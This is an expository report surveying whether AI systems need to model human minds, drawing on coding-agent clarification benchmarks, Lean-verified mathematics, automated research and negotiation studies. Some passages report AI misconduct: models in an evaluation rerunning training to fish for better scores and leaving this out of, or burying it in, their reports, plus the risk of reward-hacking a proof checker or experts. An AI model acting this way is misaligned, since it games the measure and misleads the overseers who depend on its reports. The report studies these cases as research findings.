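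Every model resolved significantly more issues with questions than without, and still more with the full issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages are not comparable with the shares of the gap given above. Measured the same way, Luna and Flash reached 65% and 55% of their full-issue scores in SWE-Clar.

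Agents could make up for some of what the summaries left out without asking the user. In the hidden setting, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried several fixes to compensate for the missing details. Qwen 3 Coder, a strong open-weight model, sometimes relied on general knowledge instead. Given a vague issue about two-digit years in dates, it drew on common technical standards and correctly guessed which rule the project should follow. It may have seen the original issue in training, but a programmer who knew the standards could have made the same guess without thinking about the person who reported the bug.

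The models seldom asked questions unless told to. In a separate experiment, they were randomly given either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask. When the prompt invited questions about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked none for 44% of the summaries. The figure fell to 18% when the prompt stressed how much success depended on having all the details. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any prompt. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The newer models in SWE-Clar had explicit instructions to clarify important details, so their results don't show whether they would notice missing details without being prompted.

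A good question also has to be one the user can answer, so choosing it takes some idea of what the user knows and the agent does not. The two Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and then ask about what they could not find there, such as exactly how the program failed. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the user did not know. It also got file locations from the user in 31% of issues, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4, although an agent can find these by searching the code.

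That idea can be quite general. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from issues and found that an agent's success fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They also had two OpenAI models write questions about such issues, and compared the questions that could be answered from the original issue with those that couldn't. The answerable questions tended to be about things a user had seen, such as the URL in an error message, while the others tended to be about the program's internal state.

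They used these findings to train a small model to ask questions that were both answerable and useful. A coding agent resolved about 37% of issues with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The small model had learned what people who report bugs usually know, but it had no model of the individual user, so at least some of the skill of asking good questions doesn't require one.

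### A second agent that models the user

Zhou and colleagues designed ToM-SWE to learn about the individual user. Its user-modeling agent keeps three layers of memory: raw records of past sessions, an analysis of each session, and an overall profile. The profile covers coding habits, such as writing tests first, and communication preferences, such as whether to answer questions at the start or along the way.

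When the coding agent is unsure what the user wants, it can send the user-modeling agent a question along with the session so far. The user-modeling agent already has the user's profile. It can also search older records or open a particular file, up to three times by default, before returning suggestions with a confidence score. The coding agent adds these to its context and continues working. After the session, the user-modeling agent reviews the conversation, notes what the user was trying to do, how they seemed to feel and what preferences their messages revealed, and updates the profile.

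To test the system, Zhou and colleagues built 15 developer profiles from 453 real coding sessions. A simulated user plays one of these developers and rewrites an existing issue as a casual request. Some of the developers are hard to question. One usually answers only the first question in a message, in fewer than 15 words, and answers nothing once work has started.

On this benchmark, the user-modeling agent more than tripled the share of issues resolved, to 59.7%, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code. The figures in the paper's introduction differ slightly but show a similar gap. Access to the old sessions was not enough by itself, at least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With plain retrieval, in which the coding agent searches those sessions itself, the share that model resolved fell from 18.7% to 14.4%.

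Retrieval had a larger effect on satisfaction, which the simulated users rated from 1 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4, the average rating was 2.57 without any user history, 3.09 with retrieval and 3.62 with the user-modeling agent, so retrieval alone achieved about half of the improvement. With the other two coding models, retrieval achieved almost none of the improvement.

Some of the gain probably comes from dividing the work between two agents. In a preliminary trial on 100 issues, a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent that did both the coding and the user modeling resolved only 27%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of managing so much material at once. The second agent does not have to be a strong model. With the small GPT-5 nano in that role, the pair still resolved 38% of a sample of 100 issues, which makes it less likely that the second agent was simply giving good programming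 advice.

The user model's benefit is also hard to explain, because the tests that decide whether an issue is resolved come from the original benchmark and don't check whether the agent followed the user's preferences about, say, commit messages. The agent probably uses the profile to work out how to get answers from this user, for instance by putting the most important question first. That would be mind-modeling, but its value would depend on how many real users are as impatient as the simulated ones.

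Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The user-modeling agent made 174 suggestions, and the developers accepted 74% unchanged and another 12% with changes. Its suggestions were much less successful when the request was extremely vague. The study shows that the agent often guessed correctly what a developer wanted, but without a comparison group it doesn't show that the developers got more done.

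### When the user doesn't know either

Suppose an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add code that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the response was lost. If the agent does what the owner asked, some customers will pay twice. The owner would object to this but can't warn the agent, because the owner thinks the first payment failed.

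Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, which introduces the benchmark TiGanEval. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's code, records or test runs. The simulated user's first instruction covers at most two of the five and may rest on a mistaken idea of what is causing the problem. For comparison, the agents also do each task with an instruction that spells out everything.

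With the full instruction, the eight frontier models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks. With the partial instruction, they met them all at the first attempt in 3% to 28% of tasks. Each model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points over all tasks, and by 55 to 75 points on the software tasks alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9% over all tasks.

These losses are about as large as those in SWE-Clar, where removing both the complete requirements and all client contact lowered scores by 69 and 66 points. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks use different tasks and mostly different models. But it shows that leaving requirements out of an instruction can lower scores this much even when those requirements are not in the user's head. A large drop in scores when instructions are vague is therefore weak evidence that a task depends on modeling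 the user's mind.

TiGanEval mostly measures inference about the task. In the payment example, the agent has to read the logs and notice that the money has already moved. It also has to know that shop owners don't want to charge customers twice, but that is a general fact about people. As with the chocolate in the basket, the facts of the situation are enough, so the agent doesn't need to represent this owner's false belief that the payment failed, though doing so would help it explain the problem.

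A better understanding of the user would not supply the missing facts either. If the agent asks about something the simulated user does not know, the user says so and tells the agent to find out from the project. Users can report the problems they run into after each delivery, but even after four deliveries with such reports, no model succeeded as often as it did with the full instruction.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by these eight models and four smaller ones. In 25, the agent replaced a documented project rule with one of its own. In 21, a test run showed the error but the agent never fixed it. In 10, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. Only this last group has much to do with the user's mind, and there the agent needed to trust the records over the instruction.

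Real coding sessions contain both kinds of missing requirement. Liu and colleagues' annotators studied 100 recorded sessions and judged that 56% of the first requests were incomplete. They also judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements users added later from what it had already seen, such as error messages and the state of the project. The annotators had hindsight, and the agent had also seen the user's earlier messages, so the share it could have inferred without thinking about the user is probably lower. Even so, a good part of what looks like misunderstanding the user may come from not checking the project.

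### What simulated users leave out

Apart from the recorded sessions and the three-week study with developers, all of these results rely on software to play the user. The software is usually a language model. In SWE-Clar it is GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also one of the coding models tested. The supervising model sent back about 300 of the 4,418 replies it reviewed because they were wrong. *SWE-WhatIf*, citing earlier research, warns that simulated users can behave and fail differently from real ones.

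A simulated user who knows every detail of an issue and answers patiently makes asking questions more useful than it would be with a busy person who has half forgotten the bug. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be too cooperative. In ToM-SWE, each simulated developer follows a written profile, and GPT-5 rewrote the old sessions to match it. Real people are less consistent, so their preferences are probably harder to learn, and the benchmark may overstate how much a user model helps.

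One alternative is to write the user's lines in advance. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed goals, technical details or precise terms from short programming problems and gave the simulated user a fixed script. OpenAI's GPT-5-Coder identified 66% of the missing technical details in its first reply and had cleared up 95% by the end of a longer conversation. A script makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can only cover questions its writers foresaw. Short programming problems also leave far less to find out than a freelance commission does.

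### Does a written specification remove the need?

A coding agent with a thorough specification needs to infer little about the particular client. With complete requirements, Luna and Flash passed 75% and 71% of SWE-Clar's tasks and identified almost everything the client wanted. These results partly support the view that users should write better instructions.

But the mind-modeling then falls to whoever writes the specification. The writer has to work out what the client wants, including things the client takes for granted, and judge what the reader will not know. SWE-Clar's complete requirements, for example, come from recorded conversations between clients and human freelancers. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from these conversations, inferring some from context, and two human reviewers checked the resulting tasks for consistency. By the time a coding agent received the complete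 requirements, the freelancers and another language model had already done much of the work of understanding the client.

Clients who write their own specifications know what they want better than anyone, but they still have to guess what the agent does not know, and they cannot write down a requirement they are unaware of. The shop owner could have written a long, careful specification for the payment module and still have asked for the wrong thing, so the agent would need to check the logs with or without one.

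It still matters for AI safety who does the modeling, because a coding agent may need much less ability to model people if a person writes the specification. But writing it takes the person's time, and some requirements will emerge only after the work has begun. In the conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came up later, so a specification written at the start would have needed revising.

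## Mathematics and science: work with a goal that can be checked

An exactly worded mathematical statement contains everything needed to determine whether a proof of it is correct, whereas a request for software may leave out much of what the client wants. A computer can check the proof without knowing who asked for it or why, so an AI system can search for one without modeling anyone's mind. The same is true of some problems in science. But people still choose the problems, and they usually want to understand the answers.

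### From statement to reward

Most computer-checked mathematics now uses Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes the statement in Lean, where "even" means "twice some whole number". A model then proposes a proof: call the numbers 2a and 2b, so their sum is 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number. Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions and from theorems it has already accepted. If a step fails, Lean returns an error and the model can try again.

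Developers can turn the result of the check into a reward for training:

R(s, p) = 1 if Lean accepts p as a proof of s, and 0 otherwise

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, makes the kinds of steps that led to accepted proofs more likely. The reward depends only on the statement s and the candidate proof p. A model might still find it useful to imagine how a particular mathematician would attack the problem, but a proof that no person would have thought of would get the same reward.

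Even cheating would not require a model of a person. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let a false proof through. A system trained on the reward above might learn to exploit such a bug, which would require it to understand the software.

Modeling human minds becomes more useful when people do the checking. Aarhus University distinguishes formal systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which write their proofs in Lean, from informal systems, which write in ordinary language for human experts to check. If experts' verdicts set the reward, a flawed argument that convinces them gets the same reward as a correct one, so a model can get more reward by learning what experts tend to overlook.

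### Systems that learned without human examples

Even if the reward doesn't involve people, a system might have to learn from people before it can earn any. The best test of this comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind gave a program called AlphaGo Zero only the rules. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After each game, training adjusted its network to predict the winner better and to favor the moves its search had found strongest. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

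That earlier version had learned from human games, but it also differed in design. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate expert human players. This network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which had learned what wins instead of what people would do, was beating it within a day of starting to train.

The next version, AlphaZero, used a single method to play Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) matched it against Stockfish, a leading chess program that at the time judged positions by rules people had written and tuned. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

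A scientific system can likewise learn mostly from physical and biological data. AlphaFold, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues described in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms, because two positions that tend to change together in evolution are often close together in the folded protein. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had measured. People chose which proteins to measure, but a protein's shape does not depend on what anyone believes. In a 2020 contest on structures that were not yet public, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

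These systems are narrow, and Go is unusually convenient because self-play supplies endless games at the right level of difficulty. Mathematics has no such supply of worthwhile statements, and even the mathematical system most similar to AlphaZero did not start from the rules alone. AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean, trained on about 80 million formal statements that a language model had translated from about a million human-written problems. Its network had already learned from code and mathematical text.

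### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error.

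One of the papers concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros still in question have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier work had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Soon afterward, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the full hypothesis in Lean. Their proof is listed in *Math*, a news feed from AIAIAI.FYI.

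In December, Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we allow √−5, for example, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure the failure with an object called the class group. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of this group, one for each odd prime. For number systems built from the square root of a negative number, they predicted an average of exactly 2. The case of the prime 3 had been known since 1971, and the longer DeepMind paper proves the case of 5.

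A system of AI agents called Cogentic generated the arguments, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026). An article in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), reports that Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, which accepted them. The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator.

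### What people supplied

Mathematicians had done some of the work before these systems started, by deciding that these open problems were worth solving. Someone also had to make sure that the formal statement matched the problem mathematicians had in mind, because Lean checks only the statement it receives. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes a count from the Xena post that found about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

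Matching a formal statement to a problem requires knowing what mathematicians mean by their terms, but usually not much about any individual. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of the 7/8 result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. There would be more room for one with newer concepts that have no agreed formal definition.

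People seem to have given less guidance during the work as the year went on, at least at OpenAI. In February, the company ran a model on ten research problems set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff suggested when to retry, asked the model to clarify proofs after experts had commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. By August, a newer model was finding the arguments itself, and people worked with it to turn them into manuscripts, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The 7/8 result did not come from this standard procedure.

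People also judge whether a result is interesting, which Lean cannot do. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the objection and rejects it, comparing it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. If Aaronson is right that a theorem can be valuable even if nobody wanted it beforehand, a system could do valuable mathematics without predicting what mathematicians want, though it might also produce a great deal that nobody reads.

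None of this shows that a system could do such mathematics without having learned from people. Language models are trained on human text long before they receive any reward from Lean, and they learn about people from that text as well as about numbers. DeepMind trained one Go system with human examples and one without, then compared them. Nobody has done the same for research mathematics. Such a comparison would also help assess proposals to train AI only on science.

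### Research that other researchers judge

Much research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

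The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Several of the faults they found concern how the writing comes across to a reader. One reviewer called it "dense and heavily hedged", and the other could not tell what was important in it. The agents could consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts but listed the most damaging ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, so they seem not to have grasped which objections would matter most to an expert.

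Other faults had little to do with modeling minds. The agents dropped promising ideas after small tests, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. With a better understanding of the reviewers, the agents might have predicted that the papers would fail, but they would still have needed better experiments.

An evaluation by the research group Epoch AI helps separate the two kinds of fault because it scored agents on a metric rather than on reviewers' opinions. Epoch asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for training time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Newer models that had probably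 seen the published paper in training still did not fully match its result. So agents can fail at open-ended research even when no reader's opinion counts, and we can't attribute most of the failure in Kirgis and colleagues' study to weak mind-modeling. However, the two studies cover only three research questions between them, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

The write-ups in Epoch's test needed a skeptical reader. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would improve their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out. Owen and Bye could not tell how deliberate this was. Either way, someone had to check the work by hand, which the Lean proofs largely avoid.

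Choosing the question may be even harder. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested a coding agent that picked its own topics and produced five finished papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but rated their novelty and generality low. The paper concludes that such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter. A question can matter because answering it would explain something about the world, or because it would change what other researchers think and do. Only the second reason requires a model of those researchers, and as far as we know nobody has measured how much such a model helps in choosing good questions.

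Everyday research work involves all of this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standard they expect of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Some of the remaining 35% may come from misjudging what colleagues or readers want, but some may come from missing facts. In TiGanEval, for example, a project's records hold much of what a research instruction leaves out.

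### Explaining results and running studies with people

A proof that Lean has accepted may still be unreadable. Aaronson expects that once mathematicians understood the ideas in the October papers, they could do many new things with them, some of them practical. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. Explaining a proof well requires some modeling of what the reader already knows and where they are likely to get stuck, even though finding the proof did not. A general picture of what, say, number theorists know may be enough for a paper, but a conversation with one confused reader would need more.

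Aaronson also mentions the alternative of leaving both the understanding and the applications to AI. If AI systems passed their results to each other in Lean and people saw only the final products, much less of the work would involve explaining things. But people would no longer understand the mathematics they relied on.

Studies with human participants require mind-modeling earlier, at the design stage, because participants form beliefs about the study and act on them. In a well-known example from 1962, the psychiatrist Martin Orne described looking for a task so pointless that participants would refuse to do it. He had them add columns of numbers, then tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They kept going for hours, and many said afterwards that they thought it was something like a test of endurance. An experimenter who had not considered what participants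 might believe could easily have concluded that people don't mind tedious work.

An agent could learn standard precautions against this as plain rules, such as keeping both patients and doctors in a drug trial from knowing who received the real drug. But known precautions may not be enough for a new kind of study, which may need someone to imagine how a participant will interpret the instructions.

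### Predicting what people will choose

Behavioral science studies human minds. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, an attempt to build a general model of human behavior in experiments. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, including gambling tasks, memory tests and games of learning by trial and error, with over 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They wrote every experiment out as text and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1-70B to predict each choice from the instructions and whatever the participant had seen and done so far. The training left the original model unchanged and added new parameters amounting to about 0.15% of its size.

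Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. They scored it by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what people actually chose. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular experiments scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Taking exp(−score) gives the typical probability each model assigned to the actual choice, which was about 64% for Centaur, 57% for the psychologists' models and 56% for plain Llama. So plain Llama, which had learned mostly from ordinary text, was already almost as good at predicting these choices as models designed for the purpose.

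Centaur also predicted choices better than plain Llama when the researchers changed a task's story, for instance by replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a task that had always had two.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it works as people do. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, point out that it can recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Liu and Ding, two researchers at Zhejiang University, replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur still made choices much like those in the original experiments. This suggests that it relies partly on statistical regularities in the records, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice, rather than on understanding the instructions.

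The objection matters less for predicting choices in familiar kinds of experiment than for replacing participants in a new study, where Centaur would have to follow the instructions and would have no records to imitate. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur more modestly, to improve a simple theory of how people in an experiment chose between two products using expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the theory did not, and used them to revise the theory. The new version was still simple enough to write down and predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

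## Negotiation and strategic games

Predicting people's choices is most valuable to someone whose own result depends on them, as in a negotiation. A good opponent model, which estimates the other side's preferences, beliefs or next moves, should help in these situations, but it is not always necessary. Computers have beaten the best human players at some strategic games without one. Language models also do not always get better deals when they have accurate information about what the other side wants.

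### Poker without an opponent model

Some games have a strategy that is safe against everyone. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks at random with equal chances breaks even on average against any opponent, however shrewd. If both players do this, neither can gain by switching to another strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. In every two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy s* comes with a guarantee:

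average winnings of s* against t ≥ v, for every opponent strategy t

Here v is the value of the game, the average result when both sides play perfectly. In two-player poker v is zero, because the players take turns in the better position. A player using s* therefore won't lose on average, and profits when the opponent makes certain mistakes, such as folding a hand that is sure to win.

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. It is a clear case of strategic skill without a model of the particular opponent. Libratus first played against itself to approximate an equilibrium for a simplified version of poker, then computed a more detailed strategy during each hand. Overnight, it filled gaps in its strategy by computing responses to bet sizes that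 the professionals had often used. This brought its strategy closer to the equilibrium without estimating the professionals' habits.

Libratus accounted for the cards its opponent might hold, but not for whether that opponent was timid or liked to bluff. A player who knew these habits could win more from a weak opponent, at the risk of becoming predictable. AlphaZero could likewise learn chess and Go by self-play because both are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

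### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers before the First World War. They all move at once, and none can make much progress without allies. Players usually negotiate in private before each move, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

With seven players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a good result. There may also be several equilibria, and a strategy from one can do badly against people following another. For example, driving on the left works well if everybody does it, and so does driving on the right. An agent that practiced only with copies of itself could learn to drive on the left, which would fail among people who drive on the right.

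Researchers at Meta reported in 2021 that DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy without human data, became superhuman at a two-player version of the game. But in the seven-player game without messages, its strategy was incompatible with the play of agents that had learned from human games.

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, played the full game with negotiation. It had learned from about 40,000 online games and the messages that people sent during them. A language model wrote its messages, while a planning system predicted the other players' moves and chose its own. The planning system looked for a way of playing, π, that maximized

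expected score of π − λ × (distance of π from τ)

where τ imitates human players and λ sets the penalty for departing from what they do. With λ at zero, the system would look only for the best score, as in ordinary self-play. With a very large λ it would simply copy people. Cicero also assumed that the other players balanced good moves against human habits in this way. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

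Cicero needed human data to learn to talk, so its success alone doesn't show that the data also improved its moves. Diplodocus, another Meta agent from 2022, provides better evidence. It played Diplomacy without messages, and its training used a similar penalty for departing from a model of human play. In a tournament with 62 people, two versions of it ranked first and third. But a system can learn to predict what people do without representing why they do it. These results therefore show that predicting people's actions can be necessary in Diplomacy, but not how much a system must also model their beliefs and desires.

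### Simulated negotiators with different orders of theory of mind

*Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) tested what theory of mind adds to negotiation, using simple computer agents that differed mainly in their order of theory of mind. The agents played Colored Trails, a game for two players on a board of 25 colored tiles. Both players start in the center, each with four colored chips and a secret goal tile. Stepping onto a tile uses up a chip of the same color. Players earn 100 points for each step towards their goal, another 500 for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. They take turns proposing trades until one of them accepts or withdraws, and both lose a point each round.

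An order-zero agent does not represent its partner's goal. It records how often partners have accepted offers in the past, sorted by the number of chips each side would give up, and estimates the chance b that they will accept a particular offer. It then calculates

expected score = b × score with the trade + (1 − b) × score without it

Suppose the agent is one white chip short of its goal and has two gray chips to spare. Without a trade it scores 300, from two steps and two unused chips. Trading both gray chips for a white one would raise its score to 800. If partners have accepted 220 of 250 offers to give two chips for one, the estimated chance of acceptance, b, is 0.88 and the expected score is 740, ignoring the cost of the round. Trading one gray chip for two white ones would raise the score to 900, but offering this trade is better only if its chance of acceptance is above about 73%.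 The agent can choose between the offers without any idea of what its partner wants the chips for. During the game, it also lowers its estimates for some trades when it sees what the partner asks for or rejects.

A first-order agent infers its partner's likely goal by working out what it would have done in the partner's place. In one example, the partner offers a gray chip for a black one. If the partner's goal were the bottom right tile, this trade would raise the partner's score by 600 points. If the goal were the bottom left tile, the trade would add only 50 points, and another offer would have added 150. The agent concludes that the bottom left tile is unlikely. It then uses its beliefs about the goal to predict whether the partner will accept a given offer and what counteroffer the partner might make.

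A second-order agent also considers what its own offers reveal. One offer might let its partner rule out five goal tiles, and another only two. The agent can choose the more informative offer to help the partner find a trade that suits both, or it can mislead the partner to get better terms. In the simulations, agents gained limited benefits from first-order theory of mind and large ones from second-order theory of mind, which let them communicate what they needed through their offers. People who played against these agents also used second-order reasoning when their partner was capable of it.

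Theory of mind helps negotiators more when the setting is less predictable, as de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) found in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*. In their three-player game, two agents each make one offer to a third, who takes the better one or neither. Everyone can see everyone's goal, so theory of mind helps only with predicting what others will do. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same for over 1,000 games, an order-zero agent gained an average of 14.8 points from negotiating against an order-zero competitor. A first-order agent gained only 16.8, and higher orders added nothing against that competitor. When these changed from game to game, the order-zero agent gained nothing, while agents with theory of mind still did well.

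That zero partly reflects the agent's design. It based its estimates only on games with exactly the same board, chips and goal for the third player, so it had no relevant data when the board was new. It also initially assumed that others would accept any offer. The order-zero agents of 2015 could generalize from the number of chips in a trade, and they often gained from negotiating even though every game had a new board. Any system that generalizes well from past behavior may therefore get some of the advantage of theory of mind in unpredictable settings.

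Theory of mind also helped the third player. In the unchanging game, when both competing agents went from zero-order to second-order theory of mind, their own average gain fell from 15.0 to 14.4 points, while the third player's rose from 21.4 to 28.1. Each competitor expected the other to make a good offer, so it made a more generous one.

### Telling a negotiator what the other side wants

Language models can bargain in ordinary language over many terms at once. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, had two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, trade-in value, color and warranty. Each side had its own randomly drawn weights for how much each term mattered, which left room for useful trades. For example, a seller who cares little about the warranty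 can offer a better one in return for a higher price.

The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving a ranked summary of the other side's preferences to the buyer, the seller, both or neither. They scored each side's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract. Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error and unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss is about 1.7 times its standard error and might be chance. There is no sign that the seller benefited from the information.

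These averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, and the failure rate rose from 13% to 22% when the seller had the summary. If we count each failure as zero, the buyer's average hardly changes and the seller's falls further. With a second model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount, 0.070, without an increase in failures. So the uninformed buyer's gain probably doesn't come from leaving out the failed negotiations.

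The sellers' written reasoning referred to the buyer's priorities, often correctly. But the sellers could read these priorities from a list instead of inferring them, so the experiment mainly tests whether a model can use such knowledge. Cosentino and colleagues found that sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without gaining on their own priorities in return. For instance, sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

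The instructions may have encouraged the sellers to give way, since both sides were told that "making a deal is important" and later urged to converge. But an informed negotiator was also told to demand something in return for each concession, and the models often failed to do so. In another experiment, both sides had to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. This did not bring the deals measurably closer to efficient ones, where neither side could do better without making the other worse off.

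Information about preferences still helped somewhat. When both sides had it, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and deals came closer to being efficient. The models could use the information to find a somewhat better deal overall, but they could not reliably use it to get a larger share.

### Predicting actions and inferring preferences

A negotiator can be better at inferring preferences than at predicting actions. For example, a buyer may know that a seller wants a high price but not whether the seller will accept $190 after refusing $165. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both skills in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. Their method, SocialRL, trains small language models to negotiate for a user. In one experiment, they used a theory-of-mind scaffold, a fixed format in which the model states what the other side seems to want, chooses a move, and predicts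 the response.

The researchers tested the scaffold on a model with 4 billion parameters in four negotiation games: two about dividing goods, one about the price of a secondhand item, and one about the terms of a job. They first told the model to use the scaffold, then trained versions of it to imitate negotiations by the much larger GPT-5.2, using either its moves alone or its moves and scaffolded reasoning. The table gives the average results on a scale from 0 to 1, using versions trained separately for each game.

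| Game | Untrained | Scaffold in prompt only | Trained on moves | Trained on moves and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Secondhand price | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job terms | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

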